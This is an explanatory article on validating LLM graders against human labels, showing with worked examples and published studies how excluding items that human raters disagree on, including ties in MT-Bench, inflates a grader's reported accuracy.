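# Validating LLM graders only on items where human raters agree: how it inflates reported accuracy and how to correct it

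## How an automated grader is checked against human labels

An LLM grader, or LLM judge, is a large language model that scores the outputs of AI systems in place of a human rater. Developers usually test a grader by having people label some of the same outputs and counting how often the grader's labels match the human ones. Human raters sometimes disagree with one another, and if developers drop the outputs on which they disagreed, the reported accuracy covers only the clearer cases, even though the grader will also score unclear ones in use.

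Evaluators turned to LLM graders because people are slow and expensive, as *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains. The post also warns that some studies suggest graders err in systematic ways, such as tending to give higher marks to longer answers and to models of their own family. It concludes that evaluators need to check the grader itself on the specific task at hand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, likewise asks evaluators to validate a grader against human judgements "on a representative sample" in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). But Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) observe in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that many studies relying on LLM labels never explicitly measure how well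 those labels match human ones.

### From a sample to a score

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. The chatbot has produced 50,000 responses to test prompts. An LLM grader reads each prompt and response together with a written rubric and labels the response harmful or harmless. The share labeled harmful is the chatbot's reported harm rate. Before relying on that rate, the developer checks the grader on 1,000 of the responses.

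The developer first has to choose the 1,000 items. Researchers in content analysis, the branch of social research in which people ("coders") classify texts or images under written rules, settled the requirements long before language models. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask for a random or nearly random sample from the whole body of data. Many LLM studies stratify instead, taking fixed numbers from each category. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, people labeled 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five ways of framing the prompt. This guarantees coverage of the rarer framings, but the overall score applies to a population in which all five framings are equally common.

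Next, people label the sample. Hayes and Krippendorff require that raters share the same instructions and work independently. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and say that 50 to 100 examples can suffice for their statistical test of whether an LLM may replace a human annotator. In the running example, three people label all 1,000 responses without seeing the grader's output or each other's labels.

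The developer has to combine the three labels for each response into one before marking the grader right or wrong. Researchers call the true answer a "gold label", and typically establish it through expert consensus or extensive quality control. When that is impractical, Calderon and colleagues explain, they commonly approximate it by combining several raters' answers. The combined label is often the majority vote, or the median if the labels are numbers. The developer here uses the majority vote.

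Some researchers compare the grader with each human rater separately instead of with a reference label. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattery and encouraging dependence. Two raters labelled each of 90 responses, and the grader matched the rater in 86.7% of the 180 comparisons.

Finally, the developer compares the grader's labels with the human labels and usually reports the result as one number. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that across 13 medical studies, graders matched experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Other researchers prefer a score corrected for chance agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users who show signs of psychosis, reports Cohen's kappa against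 a human consensus, ranging from 0.56 to 0.75 depending on the grader. A reader needs to know how each figure was produced before comparing 83% with 0.75.

### What one table yields

Say the majority vote makes 50 of the 1,000 responses harmful and 950 harmless. The grader flags 60 responses, 20 of them correctly.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
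| Grader: harmful | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Grader: harmless | 30 | 910 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match. Here it is (20 + 910) / 1,000, or 93%. When the reference labels are treated as the truth, percent agreement is called accuracy. A program that always outputs "harmless" would score higher on this sample, at 95%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two sets of labels would reach by chance:

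kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the match rate expected if the reference and the grader each kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels without regard to content. The reference labels 5% of items harmful and the grader labels 6% harmful, so both labels would be "harmful" on 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of items and "harmless" on 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%, for a total of 89.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.930 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The program that always outputs "harmless" has a kappa of exactly 0.

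Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two raters and two labels this reduces to

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the total number of labels from both sides, d the number of items on which they differ, and n₀ and n₁ how often each label occurs. The example has 2,000 labels, 70 mismatches, 1,890 uses of "harmless" and 110 of "harmful", and alpha also comes to 0.33. Krippendorff's own small illustration is harsher. Two raters agree on six of ten items, and alpha is 0.095.

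Kappa and alpha are nearly equal in this table because the grader and the reference use "harmful" about equally often. They diverge when those frequencies differ. Kappa's chance baseline is calculated from each side's own label frequencies, so a grader that flags far too much has a lower baseline and gets a higher kappa for the same match rate. Hayes and Krippendorff regard that as a defect, since a systematic difference between raters is itself evidence of unreliability. Alpha pools the labels from all sides before calculating the baseline. It also works with any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales, which is why content analysts use it for panels of coders.

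Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of truly harmless items that it passes. If we treat the reference labels as the truth, sensitivity is 20 / 50 = 40% and specificity is 910 / 950 = 95.8%. The grader therefore misses three in five harmful responses, a problem the earlier figures did not show.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report a real case of the same kind from work at Meta. Their 1,000 labelled responses contained 83 violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms; Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B is more accurate, at 90% against 85%, but the researchers prefer A. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.81 for A and 0.75 for B. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is higher for B, at 0.42 against 0.38.

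Researchers disagree about what a low kappa means when one label is rare. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show how much rarity alone can change kappa. Two veterinary examiners judged the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 (88%), almost all of them fit for breeding, yet kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements divided evenly between fit and unfit, and left the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77. Labels in AI safety work tend to be similarly lopsided, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected scores. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa with raw agreement and measures less sensitive to skew, including PABAK, which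 for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus 1.

Dropping kappa can make a bad grader look good, though. In the running example, PABAK is 0.86 even though the grader misses most of the harmful responses. The kappa of 0.33 is at least a warning, even if it can't distinguish a bad grader from a rare label. The four counts in the table make that distinction possible, and any of these measures can be calculated from them. A match rate alone is far less informative. In *SciIntBench*, one grader agreed with the human consensus on 90.8% of responses, slightly less than the 93% here, but its kappa was 0.857 because the labels were spread more evenly.

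A grader's score depends as much on which items are included as on the formula. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, and found every grader's raw match rate 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation, cannot account for the whole gap. If both scores covered the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be 69% for the grader with the highest kappa (0.849 raw, 0.511 kappa), whereas two evenly used labels produce 50%. The match rate excludes pairs that people called a tie, and kappa presumably includes them, so part of the gap comes from this difference in items.

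### Reliability and validity

None of these calculations tests whether the human labels are right. Reliability means that raters agree with one another, or that one rater gives the same answer twice. Validity means that the label captures what it should. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a standard survey of agreement measures in computational linguistics, treat reliability as a prerequisite for demonstrating validity, because inconsistent ratings mean that something is wrong with the raters or with the scheme. But agreement doesn't guarantee validity. Three raters told to label any mention of a drug dose as harmful could agree on every item and mislabel a pharmacist's routine advice each time.

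An automated grader can be consistent and still be biased. Norman and colleagues had their graders judge the same pairs of answers repeatedly. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for consistency between runs but strongly favored one position in the pair. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

A careful validation therefore also measures how well the human raters agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses to check the grader, and a second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the grader's. The two experts agreed 77.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. On the hardest distinction, kappa was 0.52 between the grader and the human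 labels and 0.54 between the two experts, so the study attributes much of the difficulty to the distinction itself. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give up correct positions under argument, reaches a similar conclusion from lower scores, which were 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the grader on the same items.

The inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because that second comparison rests on 30 items and two similar kappas do not establish that the grader and people have trouble with the same cases. Averages can also hide a failure on one rule. In Huang and colleagues' first study, the grader agreed with the raters 86.7% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (88.9%). They then ran a second study with 20 responses for each of nine rules. On the rule against flattery, which people found fairly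 easy to apply, the raters agreed with one another on 90% of responses, but the grader agreed with them on only 70%.

### Agreed and contested items

If the three raters whose votes set the reference labels agreed on 880 of the 1,000 responses and split two to one on the other 120, the 880 are agreed items, the 120 are contested items, and the contested share is 12%. That share is realistic, since the three raters in *SciIntBench* were unanimous on 88.3% of responses, and the pairs of raters in the first study by Huang and colleagues split on 10 of 90.

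When three raters label each response and the majority decides, a response with three votes for "harmless" gets the same label as one with two, and both count equally toward the grader's score. The responses that raters disagree on are often borderline, such as an answer that refuses a dangerous request but explains part of the background. Their majority label may depend on which three people the developer hired.

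Some validation studies remove contested items before scoring the grader, either on purpose or as a side effect of how they build the reference labels. Any step that removes these items is an agreement filter. The grader's restricted accuracy is its match rate on the 880 agreed items. Its full-sample accuracy, 93% here, is its match rate on a representative sample that includes the contested items.

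The filter applies only to the validation sample. If the 1,000 responses are typical, about 6,000 of the chatbot's 50,000 would also divide a panel of three raters. The grader will label those 6,000 along with the rest, and there are no human votes to identify them. Accuracy measured on the 880 agreed items may therefore not match the grader's accuracy on all 50,000.

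## How contested items drop out of validation samples

People who regard disagreement as error see discarding contested items as ordinary data cleaning. According to *Whose truth is it anyway*, a paper on annotation in communication research, scholars in that field assume that a text has one correct interpretation, that disagreement between annotators means invalid measurement, and that consensus establishes a "ground truth". On this view, the 120 responses on which the three raters split in the running example have bad labels, and scoring a grader against those labels adds noise.

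The paper rejects these assumptions, and some researchers keep only clear cases for other reasons, such as to get a clean comparison between models or to isolate the grader's own mistakes. Contested items can drop out before anyone labels them, after the labels come in, or when researchers calculate the score.

### Deleting items without full agreement

The simplest filter keeps only items on which all annotators agree. *Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users* (Štajner, Yenikent and Franco-Salvador, 2021), which predates the spread of LLM graders, used this filter when testing classifiers for five properties of short online posts, such as whether a post is emotional or asks for information. Three annotators labelled every post yes or no for each property. They agreed unanimously on whether the writer was seeking information for 80% of posts, but on whether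 the post was emotional for only 53%. The main test sets, 1,000 posts for each property, contained only unanimously labelled posts, which the researchers call "clear cases". The researchers explain that they were comparing model designs and training-set sizes, and that many "gray zone" posts would have added noise to the comparison.

That is a fair reason when the aim is to rank models, but a poor one when the aim is to estimate how often a classifier will be right about posts in general. For emotionality, the filter removed 47% of posts, and the classifier will still have to label posts like those. After inspecting 300 annotated posts, the researchers attributed the disagreements to the complexity and subjectivity of the task, so the removed posts were not badly labelled. Often a post mixed emotional and unemotional passages, and annotators focused on different parts or required different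 numbers of emotional signals.

Štajner and colleagues built a second test set for emotionality with 500 unanimous posts and 500 contested ones, which is close to the natural mix. They used the majority vote as the reference label for the contested half. Their best model's macro-averaged F1, which reflects both misses and false alarms and weights the two labels equally, was 95% on the clear cases and 81% on the mixed set. It was 74% on the 518 posts that at least two annotators had marked as difficult. The drop cannot be attributed entirely to the filter, because the second set also came from a single platform, Twitter, a year after the original data.

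Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) deleted far less from HateCheck, a collection of short test cases for finding specific weaknesses in hate speech detectors. They wrote 3,901 cases, most of them from templates, and five annotators labelled each one. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed those 22 so that every remaining label would be unambiguous. They also removed 151 other cases built from the same templates, because otherwise the suite would have covered hate against some groups less well than others. The 173 deleted cases were 4.4% of the original set.

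This rule is more lenient than unanimity because it keeps cases with one dissenter. The researchers also published the annotations for the deleted cases, so anyone can add those cases back to see how a detector handles them.

### Choosing a task with little disagreement

HateCheck made its larger selection before annotators had labelled anything. Röttger and colleagues drew up 59 "functionalities", or kinds of content that a detector should handle, from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, excluding functionalities that fell outside the scope of single English-language texts and those for which they could not write cases with a clear label. They left out humour, which earlier work had identified as an important challenge, because whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on value judgements. The annotators' agreement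 on the finished cases was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.93, but the researchers had already left out the kinds of content on which they expected people to disagree.

This is defensible for a diagnostic tool, because a detector that misclassifies "I love immigrants" is clearly wrong. But the detector's score on such a test doesn't measure how well it handles jokes.

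*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used an easy task for LLM graders for the same reason. When a grader and a person disagree about an open-ended answer, the grader may have made a mistake or the answer may be open to two readings. To study grader mistakes without that ambiguity, the paper used answers to 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. The graders only had to decide whether each answer was correct.

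Three people judged 1,200 of the answers and on average matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time. When three raters choose between two labels, a split always leaves exactly one dissenter, so they must have split on about 4.4% of answers, compared with 12% in the running example. Because disagreement was so rare, the researchers used one human rater per answer for the rest of the work. Any contested answers stayed in the sample, but nobody could identify them from a single label.

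Even on this easy sample, the best grader, Llama-3 70B, was eight points behind the human raters on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that the researchers scaled to 100. The best-aligned graders could still give a model a total score up to five points away from the human one. Thakur and colleagues infer that caution may be wise in more complex settings. The easy sample supports that inference well because ambiguity can explain very little of the shortfall. A good result on the quiz answers would have been much weaker evidence of how a grader performs on harder tasks.

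### Disagreements that researchers settle and then ignore

Content analysts also check automated methods against human coding. *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015) describes the usual practice in fields from political science to medicine. Researchers define a set of categories and have two or more assistants code a small batch of documents. If agreement is too low, they revise the categories, retrain the assistants and start again with a new batch. They stop when agreement reaches a threshold, which in most fields is about 70–80%. After that, a single coder handles the remaining documents, or several coders negotiate their differences informally, or the researchers average the codes. This practice differs from keeping only the texts on which coders agreed.

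In this routine, the researchers ignore the disagreements but keep the documents. The repeated rounds may still inflate the result slightly. Clearer definitions can reduce real disagreement, but if a team stops at the first small batch that passes the threshold, that batch will sometimes have passed by chance.

Majority voting and adjudication, in which another person or a discussion decides the label, also keep contested items in the sample, so the grader's score is still a full-sample accuracy. A validation study that mentions "resolving" disagreements has therefore not necessarily applied an agreement filter. But unless the researchers save the original votes, nobody can later work out the grader's accuracy on the contested items alone.

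Grimmer and colleagues object to the threshold, because high agreement between coders leaves more room for error than it seems to. They define a coder's validity as the share of documents that the coder puts in the right category, and assume that it is the same for every category. Suppose that two coders agree on a share *a* of the documents. When they agree, both may be right. When they disagree, at most one of them can be. Their average validity is therefore at most

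a × 1 + (1 − a) × ½ = (1 + a) / 2

Two coders who agree on 80% of documents can be right at most 90% of the time on average. At 70% agreement, the limit is 85%. Grimmer and colleagues derive the same limit by adding the two coders' probabilities of being right. The sum equals the probability that both are right, which cannot exceed their agreement rate, plus the probability that at least one is right, which cannot exceed 1.

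The cap describes the best case, and agreement sets no useful lower limit on validity because coders can share mistakes. Reaching the cap requires assuming that coders are right whenever they agree and that one of them is right whenever they differ. Grimmer and colleagues call this assumption "Wisdom of the Coders". Keeping only agreed items and treating their labels as correct relies on the first half of it. On those items *a* is 1 by construction, so the cap rises to 100% and no disagreement remains to indicate that the labels could be wrong.

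Ignoring disagreement between coders can distort results even when every document stays in the sample. In a numerical example from Grimmer and colleagues, 70% of documents truly belong to the first of two categories. One coder is right 80% of the time and the other 90%, so they put 62% and 66% of documents in that category. The average is 64%, which is six percentage points too low. The researchers propose a statistical correction for such rates.

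In *Campaign News and Vote Intentions*, Soroka, Young and Bodet (2008) compared an automated count of positive and negative words with human coding of Canadian election coverage. They compared trends over the 2006 campaign because the two collections of articles were not identical. They describe no step that removes contested articles, so their study does not support the idea that content analysts use only agreed texts. Their coding rule did make disagreement less visible, however. Coders had to treat every mention of a party or leader as neutral unless it was clearly good or bad press, so borderline mentions stayed in the data as neutral.

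The researchers also planned to compare the automated results with expert coding of 500 randomly chosen articles. Two of the three later tested a finished version of the word list on human-coded news. Their approach was close to the opposite of an agreement filter, because the sample included stories on which the coders differed. No story was coded both positive and negative, and the two researchers interpreted the differences as genuine ambiguity in the text.

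A few cases can't show what a whole field does, and practice seems to vary. *In Validations We Trust?* (Song, Tolochko and colleagues, 2020) found that political communication researchers routinely validate automated methods against human coding, but that the quality of this "gold standard" often goes unchecked and reporting differs greatly between studies. Some advice also makes contested items harder to find. *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues, 2020) recommends that researchers with a fixed budget code more documents rather than have more people code each one. This covers more of the material, but if every document has a single coder, the contested ones remain in the sample and can't be identified, as in most of the TriviaQA data.

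### Excluding ties in MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another. That figure excludes ties. The convention is still in use; for example, Norman and colleagues' match rates from 2026 also exclude the pairs that people called a tie.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers from two unnamed models at a time. They could vote for either answer or for a tie. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, because LLM graders often favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if GPT-4 preferred the same answer both times, and otherwise counted a tie.

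"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" measures agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. This calculation uses no reference label. The paper reports agreement with and without ties, and the "over 80%" in its abstract excludes ties. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first question in each pair, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

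| Verdicts compared | All votes | Without ties | Removed votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 | 32% of 484 |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 | 27% of 242 |
| GPT-4 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 | 24% of 1,122 |
| GPT-3.5 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 54% of 3,061 | 83% of 1,567 | 24% of 1,494 |
| Claude and a person, Chatbot Arena | 53% of 3,062 | 84% of 1,475 | 24% of 1,587 |
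| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% | 20% |

In the first row, 66% of 1,343 votes is about 886 matches, and 85% of 859 is about 730. The other 156 matches must be among the 484 removed votes, a match rate of 32%. Because Zheng and colleagues rounded their percentages, the true rate could be from 30% to 35%.

The rule itself partly explains this low rate. It removes a vote if either side called a tie, so the two sides agree on a removed vote only when both called a tie. On about two-thirds of the removed votes, only one side did. If both verdicts were random, both would be ties in one-fifth of the cases where at least one was, which gives the 20% in the last row.

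Excluding ties is only a rough way to filter for agreement. It removes the votes of two raters who both call a tie but keeps those of two raters who pick opposite winners, and people still disagreed on 19% of the remaining votes. Excluding ties does tend to remove close calls, though, which people also found hard. They agreed on only about 27% of the removed votes.

Part of the increase is due to chance, since random voting produces 33% agreement with three possible verdicts and 50% with two. But GPT-4's agreement with people still rises after correcting for these chance rates with the kappa formula, from 0.49 with ties to 0.70 without them.

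Excluding ties changes GPT-4's headline agreement rate more than it changes the comparison with people. GPT-4 matched a person slightly more often than two people matched each other, by three points with ties and by four without. But Zheng and colleagues also give an upper bound for GPT-4, the rate at which individual raters match the majority of raters, which is 81% with ties and 90% without. Excluding ties cuts GPT-4's gap to that bound from 15 points to five.

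The exclusion also depends on the grader's behaviour. If a grader reverses its verdict when the two answers swap places, its vote counts as a tie and is left out of the higher agreement figure. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues gave graders pairs of similar answers from the same model. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When a grader is less consistent, more of its difficult cases are therefore left out of the score. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4's agreement with humans was ten points higher than GPT-3.5's on all votes and only four points higher without ties, but the figures without ties covered 63% of GPT-4's votes and only 51% of GPT-3.5's. The researchers note that the two graders have similar non-tie agreement but that GPT-4 has many more non-tied votes.

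Consistency also varies with the subject. In the tests of position bias, verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped in 86% of cases for mathematics and coding, but in only 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. GPT-4 was consistent 99% of the time when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and 68% of the time when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. The votes that remain after the exclusion therefore probably include a larger share of mathematics questions and of comparisons between unequal models than the full set. Unequal models are easier to judge. Among non-tied votes, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Mathematics questions are not necessarily easier, since Zheng and colleagues found that graders could be confident on them and still be wrong.

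Even the 66% figure may leave out some close calls. The MT-Bench raters could skip up to five questions if they were not confident, and they were asked to use the tie button sparingly. Skipped questions produced no votes, so no later analysis of the votes can recover them.

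## Why the score rises when contested items are removed

How much a grader's score changes when a developer drops contested items is a matter of arithmetic. Let q be the share of the sample on which the raters agreed, so that 1 − q is the contested share. Let A₁ be the grader's match rate on agreed items (its restricted accuracy) and A₂ its match rate on contested items. Full-sample accuracy, A, is the average of the two, weighted by the number of items:

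A = qA₁ + (1 − q)A₂

Subtracting A from A₁ gives the rise:

A₁ − A = (1 − q)(A₁ − A₂)

In the running example, q is 0.88 and the grader matched the majority vote on 930 of the 1,000 responses. Suppose 72 of those matches were among the 120 contested responses, a rate of 60%. The other 858 were among the 880 agreed responses, a rate of 97.5%. A developer who reports only the agreed responses gets a score of 97.5% instead of 93%, a gain of 4.5 points, which is 0.12 × (97.5 − 60).

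Removing contested items raises the score only if the grader is less accurate on them than on the rest, and lowers it if the grader is more accurate on them. The rise can't exceed the contested share of items. Raters split on about 4.4% of the quiz answers that Thakur and colleagues used, so removing those answers could have raised the score by at most about 4.4 percentage points.

All these rates compare the grader with human labels, which are sometimes wrong. The developer wants to know the grader's true accuracy, which is the share of all items it labels correctly. This assumes for now that every item has one correct label, even where people disagree. Removing contested items brings measured accuracy closer to true accuracy by discarding many wrong human labels, but it also pushes the two apart by leaving an easier mix of items.

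### Equal difficulty: the filter cleans the labels

Suppose all items are equally hard, there are two possible labels, and people and the grader are each right 90% of the time, independently. The grader matches one person's label when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). Its measured accuracy is therefore 82%, eight points below its true accuracy, and half of the mismatches are the person's mistakes.

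Now two people label every item, and the developer keeps only the items on which they agree. Both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%, so the developer keeps 82%. The grader matches the agreed label on 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 73% of all items, which is 0.73 / 0.82 = 89.0% of those kept. If three people must agree, the figure is 89.9%. Requiring more people to agree brings it closer to the grader's true accuracy of 90% but never above it, so in this case the filter only makes the estimate more accurate.

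When two people choose different labels for an item, the grader must match one and miss the other, so its average match rate on contested items is 50%. It is still right on 90% of those items, the same as on the others. The fall in match rate from 89% to 50% therefore does not prove that the grader is less accurate on contested items.

The same selection distorts comparisons between graders and people. In this example, two people agree on none of the items they split on, so a grader with a 50% match rate looks better than a human on those items. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked for this effect in published ratings of software documentation and code. They put a held-out human rater in the grader's place, used the other raters to identify the contested items, and compared that person with the rest of the panel. On contested code summaries, the held-out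 rater also showed the apparent advantage over people that GPT-4-turbo had in judging whether a summary was adequate. Over all items, GPT-4-turbo scored below a comparable human.

### Shared difficulty: the filter also removes hard cases

Suppose instead that a chatbot has produced 20,000 responses, half of them easy to label and half hard. People label 99% of the easy responses and 70% of the hard ones correctly, while the grader labels 98% and 65% correctly. Within each half, all mistakes are independent. The grader is right on 9,800 easy responses and 6,500 hard ones, so its true accuracy is 16,300 / 20,000, or 81.5%.

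The grader matches one person's labels on 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 97.04% of the easy half and 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 56% of the hard half. That is 9,704 + 5,600 = 15,304 matches out of 20,000 items, or 76.5%.

Next, the developer keeps only the responses on which two people agree. On the easy half, both people are right on 9,801 responses and both wrong on 1. On the hard half, both are right on 4,900 and both wrong on 900. The grader matches the agreed label on 9,605 of the 9,802 easy responses and on 4,900 × 0.65 + 900 × 0.35 = 3,500 of the 5,800 hard ones. Its measured accuracy is 13,105 / 15,602, or 84.0%. The same steps give the figures for larger panels.

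| Labels used | Easy responses kept | Grader matches | Hard responses kept | Grader matches | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10,000 | 9,704 | 10,000 | 5,600 | 76.5% |
| Two people who agree | 9,802 | 9,605 | 5,800 | 3,500 | 84.0% |
| Three people who agree | 9,703 | 9,509 | 3,700 | 2,324 | 88.3% |
| Five people who agree | 9,510 | 9,320 | 1,705 | 1,101 | 92.9% |

Requiring one more person to agree removes few easy responses and many hard ones. Hard responses make up 50% of the full sample, 37% of the responses on which two people agree, and 28% of those on which three agree. On that last set, the grader's true accuracy is 88.9%, which is 7.4 points above its 81.5% on the full sample because the mix is easier. The few wrong labels that remain lower the measured accuracy by 0.6 points, to 88.3%. With two people, the easier mix adds 4.2 points and wrong labels subtract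 1.7. With one person, the mix is unchanged and wrong labels subtract 5.0.

A developer who hires more raters and keeps only the items on which they all agree therefore gets cleaner labels and a more inflated score. Scoring against a single noisy label understates accuracy, and so does scoring against the majority vote of three people on all 20,000 responses, which gives 78.2%. About three points of the ten-point difference between 88.3% and 78.2% come from wrong majority votes, and the rest is inflation.

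The two-person filter comes closest to the true value in this example, 2.5 points above it, but only because two errors happen to partly cancel. A developer who sees only the labels cannot tell how much they cancel.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, make a respectable case for testing on agreed items anyway. They argue that hard items do not allow a fair comparison between algorithms, because the current theory cannot determine their correct labels. They also recommend reporting an estimate of how many hard items remain in the agreed set. Their model assumes that annotators always agree on easy items and choose between the two labels at random on hard ones. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use both labels equally often, the 100 disagreements suggest that they also agreed by chance on about 100 other hard items. About 11%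 of the agreed set would then be hard, and up to 13.8% at 95% confidence. With five annotators, all five would agree by chance on only about 1 in 16 hard items, so far fewer would remain in the agreed set.

As the panel grows in the 20,000-response example, measured accuracy climbs towards 98%, the grader's accuracy on easy responses. Adding annotators therefore makes a better test of how the grader handles settled cases, but the resulting score is a poor guide for someone who will run the grader on every response.

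Easy and hard halves are a simplification, but the case-mix effect has a general form. Let a be the probability that the raters all agree on an item and g the probability that the grader labels it correctly. If the grader's mistakes on any given item are independent of the raters', the true accuracy on agreed items exceeds the true accuracy on all items by

Cov(a, g) / mean(a)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the grader tends to do better on items that people agree on. For the two-person filter above, the covariance is 0.033 and the mean of a is 0.78, which gives the same 4.2 points. If the covariance is zero, as in the equal-difficulty example, the filter only cleans the labels.

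### Why people and graders struggle with the same items

Borderline responses are hard for both human raters and the grader to label, because reading the rubric slightly more or less strictly can change the label. Other responses are hard because context is missing. Instructions for opening a locked car might go to its owner or to a thief, and neither a rater nor the grader can tell which. If the rubric is vague, for example because it does not define "harmful detail", raters and the grader also have to decide for themselves what counts.

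Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether LLMs and people find the same texts difficult. The three researchers and 13 LLMs applied the same written rules to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases. They used two of the three to sort the texts into clear and ambiguous ones and scored the LLMs against the third, who therefore had no part in the selection. In the seven studies with higher human reliability, LLMs agreed with the third researcher on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones.

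If every text were equally hard, the two rates would be the same, so the drop is evidence that some texts are harder. But those texts may be harder only for the human raters, whose mistakes alone could produce the whole drop. For example, a grader that was right on 90% of every kind of text would match the raters on 89% of texts where the raters were right 99% of the time, and on 66% of texts where they were right 70% of the time.

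A second result from Nakamura and colleagues is better evidence, because it compares the LLMs only with each other. They used a measure of disagreement that runs from 0, when all 13 models give the same label, to 0.5, when the models divide evenly. In the higher-reliability studies, disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the three researchers were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. A value of 0.250 is about what results when two of the 13 models disagree with the rest. Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the researchers.

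The researchers then rewrote one vague set of rules, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with them. The vague rules had therefore caused much of the disagreement on that task. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer rules.

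The link also holds when researchers start with the items on which LLM graders disagree. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two LLM judges marked answers to riddles from many cultures. People disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where the judges disagreed, 8.4 times as often as in the cases where the judges agreed.

People and LLMs only partly find the same items difficult, though. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between how well two people agreed on a feature of a ritual and how well LLMs identified it. For example, people agreed almost perfectly on whether a ritual involved synchronous singing (kappa 0.92), but the best model's F1 was only 0.75. The models also agreed with one another far less than people did (average kappa 0.23, against 0.57).

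These are averages over whole features, but an agreement filter works on single items. *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026) notes that a model can find the same features difficult as people do and still make different mistakes on particular instances. Filtering can inflate the score even then. In the 20,000-response example, people and the grader make mistakes independently within each half, yet the score still rises too far because both make more mistakes on the hard half.

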